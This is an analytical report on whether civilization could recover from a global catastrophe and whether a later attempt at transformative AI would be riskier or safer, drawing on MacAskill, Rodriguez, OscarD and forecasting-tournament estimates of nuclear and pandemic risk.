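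The result depends heavily on r. In the table below, 1 in 14,000 is a much looser limit based on *Homo sapiens* alone, and 1 in 1,000 is an invented figure for man-made dangers.

| Average recovery time | r = 1 in 870,000 | r = 1 in 14,000 | r = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99.99% | 99% | 91% |
| 3,700 years | 99.6% | 79% | 21% |
| 33,000 years | 96% | 30% | 3% |

Rodriguez's figure includes only natural dangers. Survivors might also inherit nuclear warheads and stored pathogens, and once they had industry they could make more. The formula also excludes permanent stagnation, because it assumes that humanity always recovers if it lasts long enough. If there is a 10% chance that industry can never return, the chance of recovery cannot exceed 90%, however rare asteroid impacts are.

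She also warned readers against trusting the study. She wrote it between October 2019 and April 2020 and published it more than two years later as an incomplete draft, when she thought parts of it were likely to be substantially wrong. By then she considered stagnation somewhat more likely than the draft suggests, though she gave no new figure.

The philosopher William MacAskill's confidence in recovery is close to that expressed in the draft. He puts the chance that humanity eventually regains today's technology at "well over 95%", even if a catastrophe killed 99.9% of people and left 8 million. A Happier World, a video channel, summarises the reasons he gives in his book *What We Owe the Future*, using a case in which 99% die. The 80 million survivors would be about as many people as lived in 2500 BC, but they would have tools, buildings and written knowledge that nobody had then. Some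 would know how to farm, and some would probably be engineers or chemists. Survivors could also take old machines apart to learn how they worked.

MacAskill also points to past disasters. The Black Death killed between a quarter and half of all Europeans but did little lasting harm to Europe's economy or technology. Hiroshima regained its population within about a decade of the atomic bombing. However, he writes in the end notes to *What We Owe The Future* that he chose examples of strikingly fast recovery. Rome, by contrast, took about 1,400 years to regain its peak population. One Hiroshima bank reopened within days of the bombing, but in a partly burnt building, and it had to trust customers to say how much they had in their accounts. Hiroshima also had the rest of Japan to help it rebuild.

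No disaster in history has killed more than a fifth of humanity, so these cases are weak evidence about what would happen if 99.9% of people died. The better argument for MacAskill's figure is that survivors would have many chances to recover. If one community fails, another can succeed elsewhere or centuries later, so recovery fails permanently only if something stops every community for a very long time.

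Haydn Belfield, who studies global catastrophic risks, was more guarded in a comment on A Happier World's summary. He said his own book chapter concluded that an unrecoverable collapse is unlikely, but that nobody can rule it out. He thought it more important to ask which political and ethical systems would dominate a recovered world.

### Coal, oil and a hotter climate

A fuel shortage could prevent survivors everywhere from rebuilding industry. Early industrial Britain used coal that miners could reach with simple tools, but much of the world's easily reached coal is gone. A Happier World is otherwise optimistic, but it expects 80 million survivors to have an "incredibly hard time" industrialising if coal becomes hard to get.

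Rodriguez thought enough coal was left. The North Antelope Rochelle mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as Great Britain did in 1850. It is a surface mine, so survivors would not need to dig deep tunnels. But miners there use enormous machines to remove the rock above the coal, and survivors on another continent could not use the coal until they had ships or railways to carry it.

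Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilization and supervised Rodriguez's research, discusses how people could recover without much coal or oil in an interview in 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse*. Charcoal, made by baking wood without air, burns hotter than coal and is renewable. Its main drawback is the land it needs. If a hectare of managed woodland yields one tonne of charcoal a year, replacing Britain's coal output of 1850 would take about 50 million hectares, more than twice the area of Great Britain. Land would be plentiful after a collapse that killed 99.9% of people, but it would become scarce again as the population grew and farmers cleared the woods.

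Wind and water can provide electricity. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it, and the average European uses about 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy of all kinds a year. Eight million survivors would need more than six million such windmills to match European energy use per person. They could industrialise on far less energy, and water turbines produce more power than these windmills, but producing energy would take them much more labour than it takes people today.

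Oil matters less, because Britain industrialised before it had an oil industry. During the world wars, when petrol was short, many Europeans ran their vehicles on gas made from wood. Some materials would be easier to get than they were the first time, because survivors could melt down steel and copper from ruined cities instead of finding and smelting ore.

The more serious worry is that expensive energy could make economic growth too slow for people to escape poverty. Another reply to Rodriguez's essay explained that if output grows by 0.5% a year and the population by 0.7%, people become poorer until hunger stops the population from growing. Such a society might know how to build every machine described in its books but never have enough surplus to build many.

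A hotter climate was the main reason Rodriguez became more pessimistic. Nuclear winter would end within about a decade, but she pointed out that temperatures after extreme global warming would not return to today's levels for hundreds of thousands of years. If the heat made farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, humanity could stagnate for millennia. She did not estimate how likely this was. The new climate would prevent recovery altogether only if it ruined farming in Canada and Siberia as well as in the tropics. Warming that made only the tropics unfarmable would slow recovery and leave fewer places where it could begin.

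### Models of repeated collapse

Survivors might recover and then collapse again. Rodriguez thought the remaining resources would be enough to rebuild once or a few times, but was much less sure they would be enough to rebuild many times.

Cooper, who writes on the EA Forum, made a calculator that models such cycles. In it, civilization moves between stages, such as a pre-industrial stage and one in which people live on several planets. Users enter the probability of each move, and the calculator works out how often civilization reaches the last stage.

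An example shows how much the result depends on those inputs. Suppose each industrial civilization has a 60% chance of reaching transformative AI, a 30% chance of collapsing again and a 10% chance of failing permanently. If these chances stay the same, AI eventually arrives with probability 0.6 / (1 − 0.3), or about 86%. If each collapse uses up resources and halves the next civilization's chance of success, while the chance of another collapse stays at 30%, the figure falls to 0.6 / (1 − 0.15), or about 71%. The difference comes entirely from the assumption about depletion, and nobody has data from even one global collapse to check it.

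The simulation in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (April 2026) has the same problem. It follows ten invented futures over 1,000 years and runs each one 200 times. Technology rises and resources fall by fixed amounts each year. Civilization collapses when resources run out or a random disaster strikes. It then loses a set share of its technology, stays dormant for some decades, and restarts with part of its original resources. Civilization is active 38% to 100% of the time, depending on the future.

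These percentages do not estimate how often real civilizations recover. The researchers chose the values to suit each story, and they state that those for collapse and recovery are "not based on empirical observation". Their equations also restart every collapsed civilization after its dormant period, so no collapse is permanent.

Even a restart may not be a useful recovery, because the model counts a civilization as active whenever it has resources, whatever its technology. In the future called "Living with the Land", resources first run out after 240 years. Each collapse destroys 80% of the technology, and each restart provides enough resources for only 24 years. With the paper's standard values, technology has fallen to about 5% of its starting level by the third collapse, around year 490. That is too low to make computer chips, but the model still counts each restart as a recovery.

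Such a simulation can show which assumptions matter most. In most of these futures, the most important are how fast people use resources and how much they get back after a collapse. Researchers would need much better evidence about how societies change to predict real recoveries. *Simulating the end of the world*, a review of this kind of modelling, also points out this gap.

### From steam engines to chips

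Survivors who had steam engines and electricity would still be far from building AI. Rodriguez presented her estimates as times to regain current technology, but the waiting time in her model ends when an industrial revolution begins. The first practical steam engines appeared in the early eighteenth century, the first transistor in 1947, and today's most advanced chips about seventy years after that.

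Many older technologies work even when they are crudely made. Dartnell describes prisoners of war who built radios from razor blades, pencils and safety pins. During the Bosnian War, civilians made floating generators from car alternators. Nobody could improvise an advanced chip, because tiny amounts of dust or impurity ruin it. Making one requires extremely pure silicon and chemicals, and machines that place patterns to within a few nanometres.

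Chips also need a large economy. Today's chip industry buys from specialised suppliers on several continents and sells to billions of people, and nobody knows how small a population could support one. If 8 million survivors increased by 1% a year, they would take about 485 years to reach a billion, or about 245 years at 2%. The 100 years at the fast end of Rodriguez's range is therefore very unlikely to be enough to build AI after a catastrophe that kills 99.9% of people.

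All this could slow recovery without making it impossible. Each improvement in electronics is useful on its own, so a growing industrial society would have reasons to keep making them. Some survivors might reject advanced technology, but Rodriguez doubted that every group could agree to reject it and hold to that for centuries.

Confidence in recovery should fall most if researchers find that industry cannot start without cheap coal. People can rediscover lost knowledge, but new coal takes millions of years to form, and the shortage would affect survivors everywhere. Economic historians could look for evidence in places that industrialised with little coal. Brazil, for example, still smelts some of its iron with charcoal, but it built that industry when it could buy machinery from countries that had coal.

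## Whether a later attempt at AI would be more dangerous or safer

If civilization recovers from a collapse, people will probably try to build transformative AI again. They might be more or less careful than today's companies and governments. Nobody has seen a civilization collapse, recover and then develop AI, so the arguments on both sides rely on simple probability theory, the history of wars and democracies, and a lot of judgement.

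### Going through the danger twice

In December 2025, William MacAskill argued that setbacks add to existential risk because they could force humanity to repeat the "time of perils", the period in which people have technology that could destroy humanity but have not yet made themselves safe from it. He calls this extra danger Sisyphus risk, after the king in Greek myth who had to keep rolling the same boulder up a hill. He defines a catastrophic setback as one that returns civilization to the technological level of at least 100 years earlier.

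MacAskill considers setbacks that happen after humanity has built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and survived. In his scenario, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic destroys the machines and kills most of the people who understood them. The survivors' descendants again have to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

Let p be the chance of an existential catastrophe during the first attempt, and let q be the chance of a setback afterwards if humanity survives. If the second attempt is as risky as the first, the total risk is

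p + (1 − p)qp,

which is close to p(1 + q) when p is small. Ord has put existential risk this century at about 1 in 6, or roughly 17%. With that figure for p and an assumed 10% for q, the possibility of a setback adds 0.83 × 0.1 × 0.17, or 1.4 percentage points. The total is then 18.4%.

The change is much larger for nuclear war considered alone. Ord gives nuclear war about a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe directly. If it also has a 5% chance of causing a setback after superintelligence, and the next attempt at AI carries a 10% risk, it contributes another 0.5% indirectly, five times the direct risk. For engineered pandemics, MacAskill assumes a 10% chance of a setback, which adds one percentage point to Ord's estimate of about 3.3%. He uses these chances of a setback as illustrations and offers no evidence for the exact values.

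MacAskill thinks it is too optimistic to expect a well-aligned superintelligence to prevent such disasters. Several rival governments or companies might control superintelligent systems, and AI could make biological weapons cheap before anyone had built defences. A commenter on his draft objected more specifically that once robots can run mines and power stations, even a terrible pandemic might not set technology back. Robots and AI systems don't catch diseases or eat, and a few of them could hold expert knowledge of nearly every field. This objection is good for pandemics but weaker for nuclear war, which would destroy machines as well as people.

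### Many attempts

The second attempt could also end in a setback, and so could the third. If p and q are the same each time, the eventual chance E of an existential catastrophe satisfies E = p + (1 − p)qE, which gives

E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q).

With p and q both at 10%, E is 11%. If q is 50%, E rises to 18%, and humanity makes 1.8 attempts on average. The formula assumes that humanity recovers from every setback and that repeated collapses do not use up the resources it needs.

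MacAskill used it to compare two ways of reducing risk. The table shows the fall in E from lowering p by one percentage point, divided by the fall in E from lowering q by the same amount.

| | q = 10% | q = 25% | q = 50% | q = 75% | q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 5% | 18.9 | 15.8 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| p = 10% | 10.0 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| p = 25% | 4.8 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| p = 50% | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

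Reducing p usually helps more because p applies to every attempt, whereas q affects only the number of attempts. But the table compares reductions of equal size, which may not be equally difficult. Another commenter suggested comparing proportional reductions instead. If p is 10% and q is 50%, cutting p by a tenth of its value lowers E by about 1.7 points, and cutting q by a tenth of its value lowers it by about 1.4. The advantage of reducing p is then about 1.2 to 1, compared with 5.6 to 1 in the table.

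A further objection is that the attempts may not be independent. If a coin has either two heads or two tails and you don't know which, the second flip will always match the first. Alignment might resemble that coin. If ordinary effort is enough to solve it, people who solved it once could solve it again, and the later attempt would carry little risk. MacAskill accepted this but replied that it also reduces the value of alignment work today, because effort makes no difference if AI will be safe or unsafe whatever people do.

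### A setback before the first attempt

A catastrophe before transformative AI interrupts the first attempt rather than adding a second one. Humanity then faces the risk of the later attempt, p2, instead of the risk of the first, p. MacAskill's formula does not fit this case, so the one below is an original calculation.

Let s be the chance of a setback before transformative AI, and r the chance that civilization recovers from it. If there is no setback, existential risk is p. If there is one, humanity either fails to recover, which is itself an existential catastrophe, or recovers and faces p2. Total risk is therefore (1 − s)p + s[(1 − r) + r·p2]. Compared with a world in which setbacks never happen, it changes by

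s[(1 − r) + r·p2 − p].

The table uses 97% for r, the low end of Rodriguez's range for the chance of recovery, and 10% for p.

| Risk of the later attempt (p2) | Change in existential risk | Change if s is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | +0.0755s | +0.755 points |
| 10% | +0.027s | +0.27 points |
| 7.2% | none | none |
| 5% | −0.0215s | −0.215 points |

A setback lowers existential risk only if the later attempt is more than a quarter safer than the first. This threshold depends on r, the chance of recovery. If r is 99.99%, the high end of Rodriguez's range, p2 only has to be slightly below 10%. If r is 90%, no later attempt could be safe enough, because the 10% chance of never recovering is already as large as the risk from the first attempt.

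A negative number in the table does not mean that a catastrophe would be good, because the formula leaves out both the billions of people whom a nuclear war or pandemic might kill and how good the future would be if humanity survived. MacAskill suspects that a setback's effect on how good the future would be is at least as important as its effect on existential risk, but he is unsure whether a setback would make the future better or worse.

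In this formula, p is the risk still ahead when the catastrophe happens, so it falls as humanity gets through the dangerous period. Setting p to zero gives MacAskill's case, with failure to recover included. If p2 is 10%, the catastrophe then adds 12.7 points of existential risk, 9.7 from the second attempt and 3 from failing to recover. The same catastrophe before the first attempt would add only 2.7 points.

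### Ten years or a hundred

In an exchange about the 100-year threshold in MacAskill's draft, one commenter suggested that a setback of even ten years could force humanity to repeat much of the time of perils, and that setbacks of this size are more likely. Assessing these smaller setbacks would require working out exactly what the world had lost.

A second commenter agreed that 100 years was the wrong test, because a civilization that had had aligned superintelligence for two centuries could lose a century of progress and still have it. On this view, a setback matters if it returns civilization to a point before the critical stage. In the simplest version of the model, that means destroying every aligned superintelligence.

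Before the first attempt, there are no aligned superintelligences to destroy, so this test does not apply. Ten years is a better threshold here, because governments, companies and safety research can change a great deal in that time. Recovery is also nearly certain, so the formula simplifies to s(p2 − p). Its sign depends only on whether people would handle AI better or worse a decade later.

### What later researchers would know

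MacAskill expects a collapse to destroy most knowledge of alignment unless people make special efforts to preserve it. Digital records decay without maintenance, and much of the knowledge is tacit. Farming skills would survive a collapse, but few people work on alignment. A catastrophe that killed 90% to 99% of humanity would probably kill most of them and leave the rest struggling to survive.

However, the loss of safety knowledge has to be compared with the loss of knowledge about how to build AI. If survivors forget both, they may relearn both at a similar pace. A commenter on MacAskill's draft thought the worst outcome would be to lose safety knowledge but still know how to build AI. He then doubted this, because people who already knew how to build capable AI could begin useful safety experiments sooner.

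There is some reason to expect this lopsided loss. Another commenter guessed that the most important algorithms behind today's AI would fit into a small book, if readers were prepared to do a lot of work to implement them. Practical experience of which safety methods fail, and how, is harder to write down.

But later researchers might not need to inherit safety methods if they can rediscover them. Several current safety methods use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding certain behaviour, and developers use similar techniques to make models more capable. Researchers who reinvented those techniques would probably find the safety methods too. This is reassuring only if the methods also work on superintelligence, and nobody knows whether they do.

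A setback before the first attempt would also destroy less, since nobody has yet aligned a superintelligence. MacAskill replied to a similar point that losing a half-finished solution to alignment would still be a big deal.

Unlike the pioneers of AI, survivors would know that the method behind today's AI, deep learning, works. Investors and scientists could profit from learning which of the old world's technologies had succeeded, so they would study its remains closely. They might invest in deep learning as soon as they could make suitable chips, which could leave less time for safety work between the first useful systems and the dangerous ones. But faster growth could also make people richer and less inclined to fight over what they had.

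### War and compromise

Brian Tomasik's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) made an earlier case for expecting worse AI after a catastrophe. He argued that catastrophes disrupt societies and make war more likely, and that war makes governments develop technology faster, take more risks and distrust one another. He thought such governments would build the first AI they could get to work rather than take the time to build AI that reflected the values of many groups.

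Tomasik's main evidence is the history of nuclear weapons. The United States employed more than 130,000 people on the Manhattan Project during the Second World War. India, Pakistan and Israel developed nuclear weapons because of conflicts with their neighbours. Tomasik guessed that a reckless race to build AI could be 10% to 1,000% worse than a slow and cautious approach, but this range is so wide that it shows only that he prefers the cautious approach.

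Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz reach a similar conclusion in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They add that we hardly understand what has driven recent social progress, so we cannot be confident that it would resume after an interruption. By their rough estimate, preventing global catastrophes that fall short of extinction has about half the long-term value of preventing extinction. Such catastrophes do less harm to the distant future but are much more likely.

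In the nuclear examples, governments were responding to enemies they still faced. The same could happen after a limited war that delayed AI by five years, when the two sides would still be hostile and AI would be close. The examples are harder to apply to a collapse that takes 300 years to recover from. By then the original war would be as distant as the wars of the 1720s are today, and newer rivalries would matter more.

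Tomasik also considered how a catastrophe might help. Slower economic growth could leave more time to think about dangerous technology, but poorer and more frightened people would have less opportunity to do so. A shared threat can also bring enemies together. In the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, two hostile groups of boys at a summer camp began to cooperate once they had problems that neither group could solve alone. Countries founded the United Nations after the Second World War for a similar reason. But he thought wars usually lead to more wars. He added that even if catastrophes improved the future, nobody should support them, because so many people care about preventing them and there are other ways to achieve the same benefits.

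Tomasik, who was judging outcomes only by how much suffering they would cause, became less sure of his conclusion in 2015. Some catastrophes, such as an attack with an engineered virus, might kill everyone, and by that standard extinction would at least prevent humans from spreading suffering through space. He therefore stopped supporting efforts to reduce existential risks other than those from AI. He had never extended his original argument to shelters and other recovery measures, which do not prevent the disorder that follows a catastrophe and might make people less careful to avoid one.

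People who regard extinction as a terrible loss, however, should prefer even a dangerous later attempt at AI to none. In the formula for earlier setbacks, raising the chance of recovery (r) lowers existential risk whenever the risk from the later attempt (p2) is below 100%.

### Whether democracy and good values would return

The people who build transformative AI will have a large say in what it does and who controls it, so their politics affects p2. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill gives two reasons to expect worse politics after a catastrophe. The catastrophe might destroy existing democracies, and he thinks the world is more democratic today than it would probably be if history were replayed. He also expects survivors to be less cooperative, less trusting and less open to new moral ideas. The philosopher Nick Beckstead raised similar worries in 2015.

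The pseudonymous OscarD (2026) answers these arguments in turn in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* OscarD imagines that a country losing the race to superintelligence starts a war, which becomes nuclear. Nuclear winter then reduces the world's population to less than a billion. The United States and Europe suffer terribly, but so do China and Russia. Places with the best prospects include Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, which are far from the likely targets and produce a lot of food relative to their populations. These places are unusually democratic, so nuclear war might spare democracies more than dictatorships.

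Like Rodriguez's argument about scattered survivors, this answer works better for nuclear war than for an engineered virus. The virus might reach Australia as easily as China unless Australia closed its borders in time.

The argument that history might not produce democracy again is harder to assess. OscarD used Claude, an AI model, to list 74 major civilizations and score how democratic each was, then checked the borderline cases by hand. Democracy seems to have arisen independently about four times, in ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois Confederacy and Tlaxcala, a state in what is now Mexico. If each of 36 isolated societies had a 4 in 74 chance of becoming democratic, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one did. OscarD calls the evidence weak. The list also includes civilizations that influenced one another. One democracy among 36 societies would do little for AI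 safety unless it was among the first to rebuild.

OscarD expects democracies to be among the first because they tend to have faster economic growth in the long run. This relies on *Why Nations Fail*, in which Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that growth lasts when many people take part in government. But according to a review that Tomasik quotes, their theory also allows for growth in countries where a small elite exploits everyone else, as long as those countries are far behind the most advanced technology. Survivors rebuilding from old books and machines would be in this position for a long time. The advantage of democracies might appear only near the end of recovery, when a dictatorship could already be ahead.

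Tomasik thought technology was more inevitable than democracy, because military competition forces countries to adopt new technology, and China shows that a country can be technologically advanced without being democratic. However, *Democratic Resilience*, part of a review of research on societal collapse, reports that societies where more people took part in decisions tended to recover better from disasters such as large volcanic eruptions. Democracies have also generally managed crises better in recent decades. Those disasters were far smaller than a global collapse, and most societies that recovered could still trade with neighbours or copy them.

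Cultural memory may matter more than any of this. If recovery takes decades or a few centuries, Australians and New Zealanders would probably remember that their countries had been democracies, and many would want to restore democracy. OscarD doubts that such memories would last for thousands of years. The case for democracy returning is therefore much stronger if recovery is short.

OscarD expects ruthless people to do well at first by looting, but thinks that communities whose members cooperate would do better over several years. Survivors might also keep some moral beliefs, such as the belief that slavery is wrong. MacAskill still expects worse values after a catastrophe, but in the discussion of his December 2025 draft he said that he did not find the case very strong, and that people have obvious reasons to be biased in favour of their own era.

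*Odds of recovering values after collapse*, a forum question, asks readers to imagine 100 worlds in which 90% of people die and technology later recovers fully. It counts a world's values as "similar" to today's if they eventually return to their old course, even after many centuries. One respondent expected worse values than today's in 50 of the worlds, similar values in 20 and better values in 30. Another gave 69, 30 and 1. Both thought worse values more likely than better ones, though two people's guesses are weak evidence.

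The main danger of a later attempt at AI is that it might make temporarily worse values permanent. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, pointed out in reply to OscarD that such values could influence the goals of advanced AI. A totalitarian government could also take over the whole world and never lose power. Survivors' descendants might take two centuries to become as humane as people are today, which would be too late if they built transformative AI after one.

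### Warnings, time and rivals

Survivors might be more careful with AI if they had learned from the catastrophe. In OscarD's scenario, fear of losing the AI race starts the war, so survivors would have an obvious reason to avoid another race. They would learn nothing about AI from a natural pandemic.

MacAskill doubts that warnings have much effect. In *Better Futures*, he says that the world is not much better prepared for a pandemic than it was before Covid-19, and that confidence in vaccines seems to have fallen. He later added that the 1918 influenza had not prepared the world for Covid-19 either. A commenter disagreed, saying that earlier pandemics had probably improved the response to Covid-19, including the rapid development of vaccines. That kind of learning depends on laboratories and health agencies that last from one pandemic to the next, and few of them would remain after a collapse.

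A setback could also give safety research more time. This would work best if the setback stopped chip production but left researchers alive and existing computers running. Researchers could then study the models they already had while nobody could train much larger ones. A collapse would provide far more time, but hardly anyone would use it to study AI because most people would be growing food by hand.

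A war between the leading AI powers might also leave one surviving region well ahead of the rest. Without close rivals, its government could develop AI slowly. But other regions would know that whoever rebuilt first might dominate them, and they could start racing long before anyone was ready to build AI. If one region did stay ahead, its rulers might use AI to hold power permanently. Having no rivals would therefore lower one of the risks included in p2, a careless race, but raise another, a permanent dictatorship.

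### Whether the present attempt is better than average

MacAskill thinks a later attempt would probably be riskier than the first because he believes society is on course to handle AI unusually well, though he calls this a low bar. If today's society is better than average, one that developed anew after a setback would probably be worse. In his example, the first attempt carries a 5% risk and the later one 20%. With these figures and a 97% chance of recovery, a setback before the first attempt would raise existential risk by 17.4 percentage points.

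Someone who thinks today's race is unusually reckless can reach the opposite conclusion by the same reasoning. If the first attempt carries a 50% risk and a more typical attempt carries 30%, a setback lowers existential risk by 17.9 points. People who disagree about setbacks may therefore be disagreeing about how well companies and governments are handling AI now.

Whether a setback raises or lowers existential risk also depends on its cause. A war over AI is more likely if the race to build it is already bitter, and a first attempt in such a race would be more dangerous than average. Someone who puts p at 10% overall might put it at 20% in the worlds where such a war breaks out. If p2 is still 10%, the war lowers existential risk by 7.3 percentage points, but p2 would be higher if the hostility lasted until survivors could build AI again. A bitter race doesn't make a natural pandemic more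 likely, so p stays at 10% and the pandemic raises existential risk by 2.7 points.

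## How likely a severe catastrophe is before transformative AI

The calculations about later attempts at AI used 10% as the chance of a setback before transformative AI. Current forecasts suggest this is too high for someone who expects transformative AI within twenty years and about right for someone who expects it to take fifty. The chance depends on how often severe catastrophes happen and how many years remain before transformative AI arrives, and people disagree widely about both.

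### Forecasts to 2100

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people who had done unusually well at predicting events up to about two years ahead. They made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%.

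These totals include catastrophes that AI causes. An AI system able to kill 800 million people would probably be transformative already, so those deaths do not belong in an estimate of what could happen before transformative AI. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, separates the superforecasters' medians by cause and gives those of AI specialists. The medians for nuclear specialists come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, and those for biological specialists from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

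| Cause of a catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in that cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% |

Nuclear weapons and pathogens together come to about 6% for superforecasters and 12% for specialists. The sums are rough, because each specialist figure is the median of a different group. A chance P over n years corresponds to a constant yearly rate of

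1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the two sums work out at about 0.08% and 0.16% a year.

There were only 13 specialists for nuclear weapons and seven for the final survey on catastrophic pathogens. They may also have been unusually worried people. Readers of the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

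The wording of the question can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. One of its employees thought tournament participants were less affected by wording, but the tournament did not test this.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. This weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters more because of their record.

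### Nuclear war

For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the institute asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5%, or about 0.25% a year, and the median superforecaster said 1%, or about 0.05% a year.

Ten million people is about 0.12% of humanity, so this threshold is about eighty times lower than the tournament's. Any war that kills a tenth of humanity also kills 10 million people, so the smaller catastrophe must be at least as likely as the larger one. The superforecasters' answers are hard to reconcile with this. In 2022 they gave the larger catastrophe a 1.83% chance by 2050, which is about 1.3% over twenty years, but in 2024 a smaller panel gave the smaller catastrophe only a 1% chance.

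Forecasters can disagree far more on narrower questions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes how, in March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in the next month from a Russian nuclear weapon exploding over London. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest.

The historical record does not narrow the range much. Some tournament forecasters used the rule of three, a rule of thumb that if something has not happened in n years, its yearly rate is probably below 3/n. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, so the rate is probably below 3.7% a year, and all of the forecasts above are well below that. Forecasters who gave higher figures tended to put more weight on near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis. Some tried to count the near misses and guess how likely each was to end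 in war, but others objected that both the list and the guesses were subjective, and that governments may still be keeping some incidents secret.

In a 2005 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, 79 security specialists gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None happened, which may mean that the specialists overestimated the danger or that the world was lucky.

The 2024 panel also estimated how particular events would change the risk. A war between Russia and NATO would triple it, but the median expert gave such a war only a 5% chance. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it, and the median expert put the chance of an invasion by 2030 at 25%. The experts gave Iran a 25% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons by 2030, which would raise the risk by half.

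Some of these tensions have worsened since the survey. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites the next month. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Both countries can now load more warheads onto the missiles they have, which could make a war more destructive even if it doesn't make one more likely.

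The median expert thought that six policies together would halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. One was a secure network that would let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk during a crisis. But the experts gave that network only a 15% chance of being set up.

### How much soot would rise

Even a large nuclear war would probably not kill most of humanity through blast, heat and radiation alone. Whether such a war causes a collapse therefore depends heavily on nuclear winter, and doubts about nuclear winter were one of the main sources of disagreement in the tournament.

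Burning cities can cause a nuclear winter only if the separate fires merge and become intense enough to carry soot above the rain clouds. Sunlight then warms the dark soot and the air around it, so both rise further into the stratosphere. Winds spread the soot around the world, and summers become colder, darker and drier. Crops fail to ripen, especially in northern countries with already short growing seasons.

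In a 2022 study, Xia and colleagues modelled six nuclear wars that put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. In the smallest, between India and Pakistan, the world produced 7% fewer calories on average over the next five years. In the largest, between the United States and Russia, production fell by about 90% within three to four years. They estimated that more than two billion people could die after a larger war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. These estimates assume that countries stop trading food, and they mostly leave out new ways of producing it.

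In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated an Indian-Pakistani war with 100 warheads, as in Xia's smallest scenario, and got a much milder result. They modelled the fires and the smoke instead of assuming how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it quickly, and the lasting effect on the climate was small. Critics, including some of Xia's co-authors, replied that the simulated fires burned a district like the suburbs of Atlanta, which had too little fuel for a firestorm, and that the centre of Karachi or Mumbai might burn differently.

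The National Academies review of 2025 did not settle the dispute. Nobody knows how much flammable material a modern city contains, how well fire would spread through collapsed concrete, or how high the smoke would rise. Scientists can test part of the theory with satellite observations of smoke from large wildfires that reached the stratosphere, but cities burn differently from forests.

Uncertainty about whether a nuclear war would cause a severe nuclear winter matters as much for AI as the disagreement over how likely war is. Suppose the chance of a war between the largest nuclear powers is 0.1% a year. The annual chance of a severe nuclear winter from such a war is then 0.02% if the war has a 20% chance of causing one, and 0.08% if it has an 80% chance.

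### Pandemics

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, converted the tournament's pandemic forecasts into yearly rates. He used a lower threshold than the one for catastrophes, counting any pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years.

| Type of pandemic | Group | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
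|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | Superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Engineered | Biosecurity experts | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |
| Natural | Superforecasters | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Natural | Biosecurity experts | 0.14% | 0.21% | 0.07% |

The highest annual rate comes from biosecurity experts' forecasts for an engineered pandemic, which they gave a 1.22% chance by 2030 and an 8% chance by 2050. If none has happened by 2030, these forecasts imply a chance of (8 − 1.22)/(100 − 1.22), or 6.9%, over the following twenty years, which is about 0.35% a year.

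Clancy warns that most changes over time are much smaller than the spread of individual forecasts, and that the forecasters included only 14 biosecurity experts. The rise after 2030 is therefore weak evidence that engineered pandemics will become more likely.

He also points out that a forecast for 2100 can be low because the forecaster expects transformative AI to arrive first and remove the danger. The relevant rate here is the one for years before transformative AI arrives, which may be higher than the rates in the table. Clancy corrects for this later in his paper using the same people's forecasts of extinction and of extremely fast economic growth. Those forecasts implied at most a 0.7% chance a year of such a change, so the correction should be small for the next few decades.

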